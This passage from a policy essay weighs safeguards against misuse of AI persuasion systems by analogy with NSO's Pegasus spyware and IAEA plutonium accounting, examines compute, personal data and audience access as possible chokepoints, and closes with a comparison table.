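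Customers who had passed the required checks misused Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to government agencies, under contracts that limit its use to investigating terrorism and serious crime. The Israeli defence ministry must license the exports.

In July 2021 Amnesty International, the French non-profit Forbidden Stories and a group of news organisations reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected. At least 180 belonged to journalists. Amnesty's technicians examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. NSO denied that the list was of Pegasus targets. That year it also reported having cut off five customers for misuse since 2016, at a cost of more than $100 million in revenue.

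The strongest legal response came from WhatsApp, whose service the spyware had used. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users, and an American judge found NSO liable in December 2024. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages the following May. In October 2025 the judge reduced that to $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. These penalties don't show whether governments now spy on fewer journalists.

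NSO could verify that a customer was a government agency, but it could not make the agency keep its promises. A chatbot developer's contract with an operator would be no easier to enforce unless the developer read the operator's conversations.

NSO nevertheless had two advantages over the developer of a persuasion system. Pegasus gets into phones through software flaws, and when Apple or WhatsApp repairs a flaw, the customer needs NSO to supply a new way in. NSO can therefore disable a customer's system by withdrawing its help. An open-weight model that exploits loneliness or fear of missing out will keep working without its developer's help, because software updates don't remove those weaknesses. Pegasus also leaves traces that a technician can find. The target of a manipulative chatbot may still have every message it sent, but those messages can look just like honest advice.

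### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear safeguards don't rely on judging anyone's intentions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps track of the material that a bomb requires. For each period, its inspectors calculate

missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 102 kg. It should have 110 kg, so 8 kg is missing. The IAEA considers 8 kg the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb.

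The method has limits. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, ten times the amount that matters, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. They can only account for material they know about, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s alongside its inspected sites. Inspectors can also detect a violation without being able to stop it. In 1992 they found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006.

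Even so, accounting gives other governments a warning that doesn't depend on an informer or a confession. It works because a bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. An equivalent for persuasion would have to track something that misusers need and that someone else can count.

**Computing power** looks promising at first, because the chips and electricity needed to train a large model are hard to hide. Wojtowicz also gives a theoretical reason to think computation matters. He cites an estimate that a quarter of the economy is persuasion, and suggests that law, public relations and similar trades employ so many skilled people because a persuasive case is hard to find. If he is right, skilled labour used to be the scarce input, and language models are replacing it with computing power.

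But rationing computing power would achieve little. Someone who tests every selection from *n* facts has 2ⁿ selections to try, so cutting his computing power by a factor of 1,024 (2¹⁰) only reduces the number of facts he can search through from, say, 40 to 30. Real chatbots don't test every selection, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that much more training compute made them only slightly more persuasive.

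**Personal data** can't be tracked by inventory the way plutonium can, because copying a customer database leaves every record in place and an inspector would find nothing missing. Data brokers have already sold much of this information many times. A misuser can also do without most of it, at least in a conversation, because personalisation made little difference in Hackenburg's experiments. Data matters more for choosing whom to approach. Privacy law can make that harder, though not by keeping an inventory.

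**Access to audiences** is the best candidate. Most messages from strangers pass through a few telephone networks, email providers and social media companies. These companies can count how many strangers an account contacts and ask for proof of identity if the number exceeds a limit. They can do this regardless of which model wrote the messages, and without judging whether they are true. WhatsApp's role in the Pegasus case and in exposing the Cambodian scams shows how much these companies can detect.

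Access to an audience is also much harder to control than plutonium. Criminals buy and steal accounts, and the Iranian operators avoided having to build an audience by placing articles in publications that already had readers. The companies that count the accounts also earn money from the traffic, and no outside inspector checks their figures. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can reach them without anyone's permission.

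AI persuasion also has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. Inspectors can tolerate missing small amounts because a thief can't make a bomb from 1 kg. But a fraudster can ruin someone with a single conversation, and any limit on conversations low enough to stop him would also stop a plumber from using the system to answer enquiries.

The table compares persuasion systems with these other technologies on the conditions that helped safeguards to work.

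| Condition | Evidence from other technologies | Do persuasion systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few substitutes | A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. OxyContin users had generic pills and heroin. | No. Open-weight models are close substitutes for hosted ones. |
| A physical bottleneck | Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and someone has to synthesise a toxic molecule. | Mostly no. Access to audiences comes closest, but a fraudster needs only a few people. |
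| A supplier who keeps control | NSO can cut off a customer. Fortra lost control of copied software and needed courts and police to regain some of it. | Yes for hosted systems, unless the supplier is the misuser. No for open-weight models. |
| Clear signs of misuse | Missing plutonium, Cobalt Strike servers and traces of Pegasus on a phone all point to a specific problem. | Sometimes, when many accounts post from one source. Rarely in a private conversation. |
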